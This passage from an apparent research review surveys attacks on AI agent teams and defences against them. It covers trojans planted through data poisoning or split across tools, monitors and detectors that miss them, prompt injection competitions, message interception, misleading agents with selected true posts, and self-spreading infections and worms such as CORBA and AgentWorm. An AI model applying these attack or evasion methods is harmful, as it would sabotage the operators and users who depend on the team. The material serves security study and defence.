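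The other environment was Pursuit, in which eight agents try to surround ten evaders. Fang and colleagues report only reward curves for it, and only for VDN and QMIX. Reward fell in games with the trigger and returned to its original level in games without it. In the one game they examined closely, most teammates earned little for some time after the attack ended, because the altered agent had drawn them away from the evaders. This suggests that a brief attack can also test a team's resilience, though one game is weak evidence.

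An earlier version of the attack, in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024), reversed the team's reward after the trigger instead of aiming for recorded failures. It had a 91.6% success rate against StarCraft teams trained with VDN and QMIX, and changed their clean performance by 3.7%.

Fang and colleagues then tried three existing defences. Activation clustering sorts a network's internal signals into two groups, on the assumption that triggered inputs will form one of them. Spectral signatures looks for outliers among the same signals. Neither could separate 950 poisoned samples from 28,000 clean ones. The third defence, BIRD, reconstructs a possible trigger and checks whether the agent's reward drops sharply when it is present. It detected two of the nine altered models. BIRD has difficulty detecting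 BLAST because the harm begins only after the trigger has ended. All three defences assume that the trigger and the harm occur together, so the results don't show how well a detector built for delayed harm would work. Fang and colleagues call detecting delayed harm an open challenge.

BLAST needs a simulator and the other agents' policies, and a contractor who trained the grid company's inverters would have both. But Fang and colleagues tested the altered agent with the same teammates it had trained against, and the harm might be smaller if the grid company later retrained those teammates.

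### How few documents can poison a language model

Language models learn from text collected from the public web, so an attacker may not need a contractor's access. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount for a large model. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trojan was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish.

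The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

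An agent that starts writing gibberish on cue could halt a team that depends on it, but its teammates or operators would notice. Souly and colleagues did not test trojans that cause more complex behaviour, or whether their trojan survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trojan that made a model switch from English to German.

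Evidence is mixed on whether trojans survive later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a trojan with a success rate above 90% by poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, then deactivated the trojan. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 result in which trojans planted in "sleeper agents" persisted through several kinds of safety training. Training against attacks sometimes taught those models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

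In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a trojan by poisoning 0.1% of the initial training text for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The trojan was designed to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in ordinary work at that company without further action by the attacker.

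The attack succeeded more often in larger models. With the file-location trigger, the success rate after all the clean training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare-character trigger, it was at most 10.5%. Hu and colleagues counted a success if the agent took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. This measure suits attacks that need only one success, but it makes the figures hard to compare with those of other studies.

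Ordinary tests gave almost no sign of the trojan. After the initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models took the harmful action in at most 0.06% of attempts. Testing the models right after the initial training would not have helped much either, because the harmful behaviour appeared only after further training on clean data had taught them to act as agents.

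The preference training in this experiment used the same collection of human judgements as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, but it left the trojan intact. One likely reason is that those judgements reward harmless replies, so training on them directly counters a trojan that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but has little to do with which commands an agent runs.

Hu and colleagues' main attack also needed about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% came to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). The largest model still sometimes took the harmful action when the share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the length of the 250 documents.

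### Trojans divided among a team's tools

In these experiments, one model contains the whole trojan. In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead divide a malicious program into encrypted fragments and hide them in the tools that a team of language-model agents uses. When an agent calls one of these tools, it gets the correct result with a fragment attached and stores both in its memory, but no agent ever holds all the fragments. After the team has finished, the attacker's software collects the fragments from all the agents' memories, decrypts them, puts them in order and runs the program.

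Zhu, Li and colleagues tested teams built on five models, each with a manager that assigned work to the other agents. On two sets of 100 tasks, the attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, and the teams completed their ordinary tasks about as well as before. On a harder benchmark, it succeeded 51% to 77% of the time. Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the teams' difficulty in finishing the work, because the fragments come together only if the agents call the right tools. This explanation fits the difference between benchmarks but not the differences between models, since the attack succeeded least often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed the most tasks on the harder benchmark without an attack.

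The attack needs a lot of access. The attacker must control several tools, write the instruction that sends a particular agent to one of them, read every agent's memory, and run software on the result. Without the specially written instruction, the success rate was close to zero. An attacker with this much access could probably steal the data in simpler ways, so the main advantage of dividing the program is that checking any one tool's output won't reveal the whole program.

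Matsuoka argues that researchers should always state where such an attack is stored, because replacing the model would remove a trojan in its parameters but not one in a tool or a shared memory. In this case the models are unaltered and the agents cooperate normally throughout, so their success in the joint task is no evidence that the team is safe.

### Catching a divided trojan while the team works

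In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this attack to test how early a monitor could detect it. They recorded 2,082 runs by teams built on five fairly small models. At least one tool delivered a fragment in 981 runs, and in 428 of those (43.6%) the program was assembled and ran. The success rate ranged from 14.5% to 72.1% depending on the model, well below the figures in the original study.

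A simple statistical detector that monitored each run in progress flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left in runs that averaged 14. The program runs only after the agents finish, so an operator would have had time to stop it. The false-alarm rate was 1.1% on runs with no fragments but 27.6% on all safe runs. Most of those alarms came from runs in which the tools delivered fragments but the attack failed. The higher rate makes the detector look worse than it is, because an operator would probably want to know about those runs too.

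The detector worked mainly because encrypted text is long and looks random. When Fernandez Arias and colleagues rewrote the fragments in their recordings as ordinary English words and retrained the detectors, the share of attacks detected fell to between 30% and 78%, depending on what information the detector received. False alarms were held to about 1% of runs without fragments. Detectors also transferred badly to teams with different tools. At its usual alarm threshold, one trained on teams using weather, news and map tools detected none of the attacks on teams using a database.

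Monitors that look for bad behaviour did even worse. A safety model trained to judge agents' actions flagged 91.8% of all runs, whether or not they had been attacked. The agents reasoned normally at every step, so the monitors had no misbehaviour to find. However, dividing the program among agents did little to hide it. While the fragments were still encrypted, a detector that saw one tool result at a time did about as well as one that read the whole run so far.

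### Searching a finished model

A buyer may want to check a model for trojans before using it. In the TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, teams of researchers tried to tell clean models from trojaned ones in repeated rounds. Two approaches did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models with known clean and trojaned examples for comparison, and the oddities become too faint in large models. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input change that would reliably produce a suspicious response. It needs much more computing but remained more effective as the models grew.

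Detectors that scored highly in these rounds did not always do as well on other trojans. Four detectors perfectly separated clean from trojaned language models when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. A trojan that works only sometimes may still be enough for an attacker who has many chances to use it.

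Clean models also cause false alarms. A model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. An attacker can exploit such a "natural trojan" without tampering with the model, so a false alarm about sabotage may still point to a real weakness.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain it is gone. They also call the older detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, which have too many possible inputs to search. They leave trojans in multi-agent reinforcement learning to future research, so the programme's results provide little evidence about attacks like BLAST.

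A team could also use its own agents to detect trojans. In PeerGuard, which Reese and colleagues describe without giving success rates, agents write out their reasoning and check each other's. A trojaned agent may jump from the trigger to the attacker's answer, leaving reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion. The method should work best when the agents run different models, since a checker with the same trojan might respond to the same trigger. It would not help against *Collaborative Shadows*, where the agents' reasoning is sound.

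### Trojans that no practical search can find

Some trojans may be impossible to find with any feasible amount of computing. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued this in 2022, using digital signatures like those that help the loyal generals. The attacker adds a hidden check to a model. If unimportant details of an input, such as the last digits of its numbers, form a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester without the attacker's secret key would have to forge a signature to set off the trojan, so finding it by trying inputs is infeasible if forgery is.

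This argument assumes that nobody can forge the signatures in a reasonable time, that the input has room for a signature, and that the tester can only query the model. Most computer security also relies on the first assumption, but nobody has proved it. The third is needed because someone who can read the model's parameters might notice the mechanism that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to hide a trojan from a tester with full access to the parameters, but only for some simple kinds of model and under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

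A defender may be able to disable a trojan without finding it. If an inverter's trojan reads a signature in the last digits of the voltage measurements, rounding the measurements could destroy the signature, unless the attacker designed it to survive rounding. Reese and colleagues cite other work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that defenders might neutralise trojans without first detecting them perfectly.

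### Reaching a real supply chain

All these experiments began with the attacker's material already in place. Fang and colleagues controlled the retraining, and Zhu, Li and colleagues controlled the tools. Souly's and Hu's groups put their documents directly into the training text. Hu and colleagues added theirs to FineWeb, a public collection of web text, after its makers had filtered it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes three stages that planted text must pass before it can poison pretraining data. A website has to let outsiders add text, the software that collects web pages has to capture it, and the text has to survive the filters that remove duplicates and low-quality pages. The attacker has little or no direct control over these stages.

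*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often poisoned pages might get into training data. It studied tools that website owners use to feed misleading or useless pages to AI companies' crawlers, and found one such page in the released version of FineWeb. A reconstruction of FineWeb's filters let through 3% of the pages from the tool that made it. At that rate, an attacker would need crawlers to collect about 8,300 pages for 250 to get into the dataset. Text written for an attack might get through much more often, since examples from published poisoning attacks passed the filters about as often as clean text.

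An attacker who poisons the web also can't choose which company trains on the poisoned pages or which team ends up using the model. A contractor or tool supplier can target one customer and avoid all three stages. Researchers have mostly studied what such an insider could do, and have published little on how often customers check the work or how likely they are to catch the change.

Reese and colleagues report no hidden triggers in use outside research, and the malicious models that investigators have found in public repositories relied on ordinary harmful code. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no public case of an attack that progressed from a dormant trojan to coordinated damage by many agents. Available detectors miss many trojans, so these findings are stronger evidence that such attacks are not yet common than that nobody has planted a trojan.

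## Experiments with one corrupted message or member in language-model teams

A few sentences in a web page, an email or a teammate's message may be enough to make a language model misbehave, even if the attacker hasn't planted a trojan in it. A team of models exchanges many messages that an attacker could write or alter.

### Why ordinary text can work as an attack

A language model receives its instructions and working material as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to instructions from the developer and the user, but this priority is a learned tendency and is not enforced the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

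Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, put an instruction in an invisible part of a web page and asked a simple agent to summarise the page. In 98% of 50 runs, the agent adopted a role that the hidden text assigned, such as sports analyst. Telling the agent in advance what not to do only lowered the rate to 94%. When the researchers also told it how to respond, the rate fell to 0%. They mostly used small, older models, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

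A teammate's message can serve an attacker better than a web page because the agent receiving the message is usually expected to act on it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, describe a two-agent team in which the assistant had trouble recognising harmful instructions from its partner because its role was to follow them. They also found that agents trusted teammates' descriptions of their own work too much. In one case, an agent spotted a bug in a teammate's program, but approved the program after the teammate sent back the same faulty line with a comment saying that the bug had been corrected.

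### How often single agents follow planted text

The largest test of planted instructions is a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Each scenario began with the agent partway through a task, such as sorting a user's email. The participant controlled part of one email, file or web page that the agent was about to read, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking a message about a contract deadline as read.

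In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Concealment would matter in a team too, because an orchestrator may see only a worker's final reply.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Agents that used tools such as shopping or home-automation accounts were hijacked more often (4.8% of attempts) than agents that wrote code (2.5%).

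An average success rate per attempt can hide differences between scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have beaten the model in about 30 scenarios, but they beat it in only 13. Its weaknesses were therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios, where an attacker's chances were much better than 0.5%. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

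Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A team that mixes brands of model may therefore gain little protection, since text that fools its strongest member can often fool the rest.

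The participants could see the agent's conversation up to that point, which few real attackers could, so the researchers treat the measured success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. The models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. In the reruns, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had added, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

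### One faulty member

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when one member of a team keeps making mistakes. They used six existing systems, two for each of three team structures, on programming, mathematics, translation and grading other models' answers. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to each other. In a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent judges or directs others who also talk among themselves. The researchers either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted errors into its messages, by default in 20% of the lines.

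On average, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear teams. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods), so the ranking is more reliable than the exact sizes. The ranking was the same for both methods and both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell most in programming (22.6%) and least in translation (4.7%).

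The hierarchical teams had an easier test than the ranking suggests, because their faulty agent was always a worker and never the judge. In the two other systems where the researchers compared these roles, a faulty agent that gave instructions did more harm than a faulty worker. In MetaGPT, a system modelled on a software company, the programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

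Subtle errors also did more harm than obvious ones. When the researchers raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Teams sometimes even did better with inserted errors than without them, and one debating team's grading improved by up to 12.1%. In a programming task, an obvious inserted error led a teammate to ask for a correction, and the team fixed an older bug at the same time.

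In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on three models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models). They studied accidental faults, such as lost, shortened or garbled messages, in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks under these faults, while linear and hierarchical teams completed only about 3%.

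The two groups of researchers built their hierarchies differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier ranking. In the earlier hierarchical teams, the top agent saw several agents' versions of the same work. In the newer ones, the supervisor received a worker's evidence by only one route, while the flat team had a second route that carried an undamaged copy to the final decision-maker. In both experiments, the teams that coped best gave the decision-maker more than one source.

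The gap between 53% and 3% is partly because most faults hit the handover of finished evidence, where the flat team had a spare route. When the request to the worker was lost, there was no evidence to send by either route, and the structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The spare route would also protect less against an attacker who could alter both copies. Structure still mattered more than the choice of model. In a matched set of runs, switching to the flat structure fixed 19% to 27% of the failures, while switching models fixed at most 4.5%.

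Zhou and colleagues also recorded whether each fault gave an immediate warning. Among the failures they could fully trace, 76.2% of those caused by incomplete messages gave none, while the loss of the whole evidence message always gave one. An attacker would therefore often do better to remove part of a message than to block it. In the grid company's control room, the orchestrator can detect that the forecasting agent has sent nothing, but a forecast missing the line about a heatwave may look complete.

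### Altering messages between honest agents

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked teams with no compromised members. Their attacker intercepts the messages sent to one agent and uses its own language model to write instructions for that agent. The attacker adjusts these instructions as the conversation develops, but can't interfere with any other agent or link.

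The attacker tried to make the team either produce a specific wrong output or refuse to help. On multiple-choice questions, the wrong output was an answer shifted four letters along the alphabet, such as F instead of B. On programming tasks, it was code with an added function that scanned the user's file names. The table gives success rates against teams of GPT-4o agents built with AutoGen, a common software framework.

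| Structure | Changed answer (biology questions) | Added function (programming) | Refusal (biology questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| All members connected | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random links | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

Discussion among the members roughly halved the attacker's success at changing answers, probably because members could see that F is not a valid answer to a four-option question. Discussion did little against the added function, which left the rest of the program working. Extra members seem to help when the corruption conflicts with something they can check.

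The attacker's choice of target could cancel this benefit. When the attacker targeted the last of three speakers in the fully connected team instead of the middle one, its success rate at changing answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree, targeting a higher-level agent instead of one of its subordinates raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%.

He et al. also attacked two complete programming systems. Against MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent it targeted. Against ChatDev, it never worked when it targeted the two most senior agents, because the system fixes the goal and output format for each phase of the work. It succeeded 45% to 69% of the time when it targeted agents that helped write the code.

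Digital signatures, which let Lamport's loyal generals detect altered orders, would also let an agent reject a replaced message. The interception attack can therefore work only if the team does not use signatures or the attacker controls a component that the team trusts to relay messages. Signatures do not stop a hostile member from misleading the team, because it can sign its own messages.

A corrupted member's success may depend on how persuasive it is. A study by He and colleagues used three versions of the attacker's instructions, with progressively stronger claims of expertise, more evidence and a firmer tone. In the fully connected team, the attacker's success rate at changing answers rose from 13.6% to 30.3% and then 43.9%. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of debates by Alfonso Amayuelas and others, which likewise found that a hostile debater's persuasive skill was crucial and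 that adding agents or rounds had a limited effect. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, a two-agent team spent more rounds on the programs it got wrong after errors were inserted (11.6 on average, up from 9.8) but still failed.

These rates are for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and are not estimates for current models. Newer models may be harder to persuade, but attackers can use them too. When He and colleagues varied the models, attacks succeeded more often if the attacker used a stronger model and less often if the team did.

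### True reports that lead to a false belief

An agent that passes on only true reports can still choose them to mislead. The theory of Byzantine faults doesn't cover this attack, which Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Lying with Truths*. They took social media posts about six real news events, including the 2014 Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash, and kept those that fact-checkers had labelled true or that were not rumours. The attacker had to use these posts to make an AI analyst believe a false rumour about the same event.

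Write F for the false explanation, T for the true one and S for an ordered series of posts. The attacker looks for an S in which every post is true but

P(F | S) > P(T | S)

so that a reader of the series finds the false explanation more likely. Three of the attacker's agents do the searching. A writer drafts a story from the true material, and an editor splits it into posts and orders them to suggest a cause that no single post states. A director plays the part of the victim and sends drafts back until the false conclusion seems convincing enough. Fake accounts then publish the posts among ordinary ones. The writer may use vague wording, so the posts are true in the sense that none of them states a falsehood.

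Across 14 models, the rate at which the analysts adopted the false explanation ranged from 42.4% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 91.5% (Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024). The average was 74.4% for the eight proprietary models and 70.6% for the six open-weight ones. More capable proprietary models tended to resist better, but open-weight models trained for reasoning were fooled more often than similar models without that training. The researchers suggest that these reasoning models are better at building causal stories but have fewer safeguards.

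The main results don't include how often analysts reach the same false conclusion from an ordinary feed, so some of these errors might have happened anyway. The selection clearly mattered, though. On one event, the full attack succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a version in which a single model did all the attacker's work.

The analysts' reports then went to a group decision, made either by majority vote or by an AI judge that could also read the original posts. The group accepted the false explanation more than 60% of the time overall, and the judge did only modestly better than the vote. Voting can't be expected to help when each analyst is fooled more than half the time. If three analysts are each fooled 74% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be fooled 83% of the time. These analysts' errors were probably not independent, since they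 had all read the same feed.

### Whether the team caused the harm

An attack that works on a team might work just as well on one agent, so Yang and colleagues' September 2026 review distinguishes four ways interaction can be involved in a security failure. Suppose a planted line in a fault report leads the control-room team to approve unsafe inverter settings.

- The effect is inherited if a single agent reading the same report would have approved the settings just as often.
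- Interaction amplifies the effect if a single agent could make the same mistake but the team makes it more often, spreads it further or gives it more power.
- Combination creates the effect if no agent would make the mistake alone. Two reports might each contain a harmless-looking half of an instruction that becomes dangerous when the orchestrator merges them.
- Some effects exist only in a group. Two reviewers can secretly agree on how to vote, but one reviewer can't.

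Each kind needs a different comparison. To separate inherited from amplified effects, researchers can run the same attack on a single agent with the same task and tools. If h is the rate of harmful outcomes, one way to write the comparison is

A = (h_team, attacked − h_team, clean) − (h_single, attacked − h_single, clean)

Subtracting the clean rates removes failures that would have happened without an attacker. A value of A near zero suggests that the effect was inherited, and a positive value suggests that it was amplified. A negative value means that the team absorbed some of the harm. If an effect comes from combining pieces, researchers can test the pieces separately and then together. If it exists only in a group, they have to keep the group and change the relationship they are studying, for example by cutting a link.

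Few studies make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of agent teams. Twenty-one tested for inherited or amplified effects, but only six of those compared the team with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works against a team, but not whether the team made it worse. Thirty-six works, including some of the 21, examined effects that have no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of the 36 varied the relationship the effect depended on.

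The audit also found that works define "attack success rate" differently, counting successes per agent, per message or per run. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 40% or more for GPT-4o teams, for example, can't be compared. The competition counted every attempt, including those by people still working out what to try, while the interception study counted how often one already developed attack worked across a set of questions.

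Huang and colleagues compared teams with a single agent, and teams with no faulty member scored about 5 points higher than the agent did. One faulty member could reduce a team's score to the single agent's level or below, so it could cancel the whole benefit of working together. But the single agent had no fault, so the comparison doesn't show whether teams amplify errors.

The interception study had no single-agent comparison, but its differences between structures show that interaction affects how often the attack succeeds, at least for changed answers. Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a team's connections can determine the outcome, because they kept the model, task and fault the same and changed only the structure, though their faults were accidental. In *Lying with Truths*, each analyst was fooled while working alone, so the error was already present when the vote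 or the judge passed it on.

### Reviewers, challenges and removal

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. In one, they instructed every agent to challenge work that looked wrong. In the other, they added an inspector agent that read and corrected every message. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that a linear team of three agents solved.

| Defence | No faulty agent | Agent told to make mistakes | Errors inserted into messages |
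|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenge instruction | 74.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 76.4% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 76.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

Together, the two defences recovered more than 90% of the loss and had almost no effect on the score when no agent was faulty. The challenge instruction accounted for most of the recovery and did not require an extra member. All the agents ran on the same model, so the non-faulty ones could often spot a programming error once they were allowed to object.

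These results are encouraging about accidental errors but are weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. A program is relatively easy to check, and nobody designed the errors to get past the inspector. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attacks tailored to a particular defence have succeeded even where the reported attack success rate was 0%. An inspector that reads every message is also an attractive target, because attackers can plant text addressed to it and, if they hijack it, could rewrite the whole team's messages.

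A reviewer also needs a way to notice what is missing. The AI judge in *Lying with Truths* could read the original posts, but the attacker had chosen and arranged many of them. In the control room, a reviewer that could search all the fault reports would be more likely to notice an omission than one that saw only the reports a colleague had selected.

The team can also remove a member it suspects. Yang and colleagues describe many detectors that look for signs of a harmful agent in message content, communication patterns or an agent's past behaviour. A detector that monitors only one link between agents may miss an attack spread across several. Removing the agent stops its future messages but leaves its earlier ones in other agents' memories, files and decisions. The review found that researchers test recovery from these earlier messages less directly than prevention or containment.

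Removing the wrong member also harms the team, and an attacker could try to make an honest agent look corrupted. A language-model team can often replace a removed worker with a fresh copy, which makes a mistaken removal less harmful. But if the worker failed because of a line an attacker planted in a file, its replacement may read the same line and fail in the same way.

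## Experiments on attacks that spread from agent to agent

Planted text that makes one agent fail can also spread to agents the attacker cannot contact directly, if it includes an instruction to pass it on. This matters because usually only a few agents in a team read outside material, and the agents with the most authority may read only what their teammates send them.

### How an infection passes between agents

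Suppose the line planted in the control room's fault report tells the agent reading it to treat all inverter settings as approved and to copy the whole line into its summary. The agent that reads the reports follows both instructions. The forecasting agent then copies the line from the summary into the forecast, where the agent that drafts the settings reads it. That agent never saw the fault report, and the attacker did nothing after planting the line. If any of the agents also saved the line in memory or in a shared file, it could reappear during a later task.

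A simple model from epidemiology shows when such an infection grows. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, consider a large population of agents that chat in random pairs. In each round, half the agents ask questions and half answer, and only an asker can infect its partner. The transmission rate β is the chance that an infected asker infects a healthy answerer. The recovery rate γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers during a round. If c is the infected share of the population, then

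cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + (β/2) cₜ(1 − cₜ) − γcₜ

The factor of 2 appears because an infected agent asks only half the time. While the infected share c is small, it is multiplied by about 1 + β/2 − γ each round, so the infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise c levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, three quarters of the agents end up infected. Raising γ to 0.4 would end the outbreak.

If every infected agent infected one new agent per round and none recovered, the number infected would double each round, growing from one to more than a million after 20 rounds (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Infection spreads more slowly in real networks. In Gu and colleagues' model, growth can't exceed 50% per round, because half the infected agents are answering and can't infect others that round. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, growth is 30% per round, and a million-fold increase would take about 53 rounds. Growth also slows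 as more of an infected agent's partners are already infected. The model lets any agent meet any other, whereas in many teams every message has to pass through an orchestrator.

### The first simulated outbreaks

Gu and colleagues tested their model on agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads both images and text. Each agent kept an album of up to ten recent images and showed its partner one of them in each chat. The attack used an adversarial example, a picture with tiny changes. The researchers optimised these changes so that an agent would choose the picture whatever the agent planned to talk about, and both partners would then produce a particular harmful sentence. The picture went into the partner's album automatically, so an attacker didn't have to persuade any agent to spread it.

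In a population of 256 agents with one infected at the start, about 82% produced the harmful sentence in round 16 and 98% in round 24. In the largest run, nearly all of the million agents had produced the sentence before round 32, but the researchers started that run with 1,024 infected agents to save computation. Going from one infected agent to 1,024 would have taken about 17 more rounds even at the maximum growth rate.

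Smaller albums raised the recovery rate, because each new image pushed out an old one. With room for two images instead of ten, 44% of agents were infected in round 16 instead of 85%, but the infection still reached 90% by about round 24. In some failed attacks, the picture kept spreading but stopped producing the harmful sentence. The agents only chatted and had no joint task, so the experiment did not measure any loss of cooperation.

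Malicious text can also spread from agent to agent. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) attacked teams of GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 agents that worked in a line, where only the first agent read the infected email, PDF or web page. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an instruction that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent, while a self-copying one could reach the rest. But when all the agents shared one message history and the aim was to steal data, the instruction that didn't copy itself worked somewhat better in longer lines, probably because the agents had less to do.

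GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising the attacks, but attacks on it succeeded more often overall because GPT-3.5 often garbled the text or failed to carry out the instructions. Transmission therefore depends on an agent's competence as well as its ability to recognise attacks, and a more capable model can spread them more effectively.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in the smallest town and about 10.7 in the largest. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by importance scores from a language model, and the spread depended on a line in the infected text instructing that model to score it 10 out of 10. Without that line, the text scored 1.94, the agents stopped recalling it, and the infection died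 out after three turns.

A false belief can spread between agents without any instruction to copy it. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024), Ju, Wang and colleagues used a two-stage attack to make agents pass on false or toxic claims in conversation, without directly manipulating their prompts. The manipulated agents kept their basic abilities, so ordinary competence tests would have been unlikely to identify them. When honest agents stored their chats and retrieved them later, the claims still affected them.

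Contagious blocking is the attack that most directly fits the definition of destabilisation. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) used an instruction that makes an agent repeat a useless response indefinitely and send the same instruction to its neighbours. The instruction can look harmless, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests may not refuse it. The researchers tested the attack on four models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash) in two software frameworks, with ten trials per setting.

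In teams of ten agents that shared their chat histories, the attack blocked 30% to 92% of members, depending on the model and framework. A simpler instruction, to repeat the last action 100 times and ask others to do the same, blocked 31% to 64%. The self-sustaining attack had a clearer advantage in teams with restricted links, where it blocked 57% to 98% of members, compared with 32% to 82% for the simpler instruction. In most settings, the share of members blocked fell as the team grew from three to ten.

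### Worms in agent software

These experiments used research set-ups and models that are now old. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents, on an isolated network. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. This one consists mostly of plain language, and it gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into the file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The agent then carries out the instructions whenever it restarts and passes them to other agents in its group chats.

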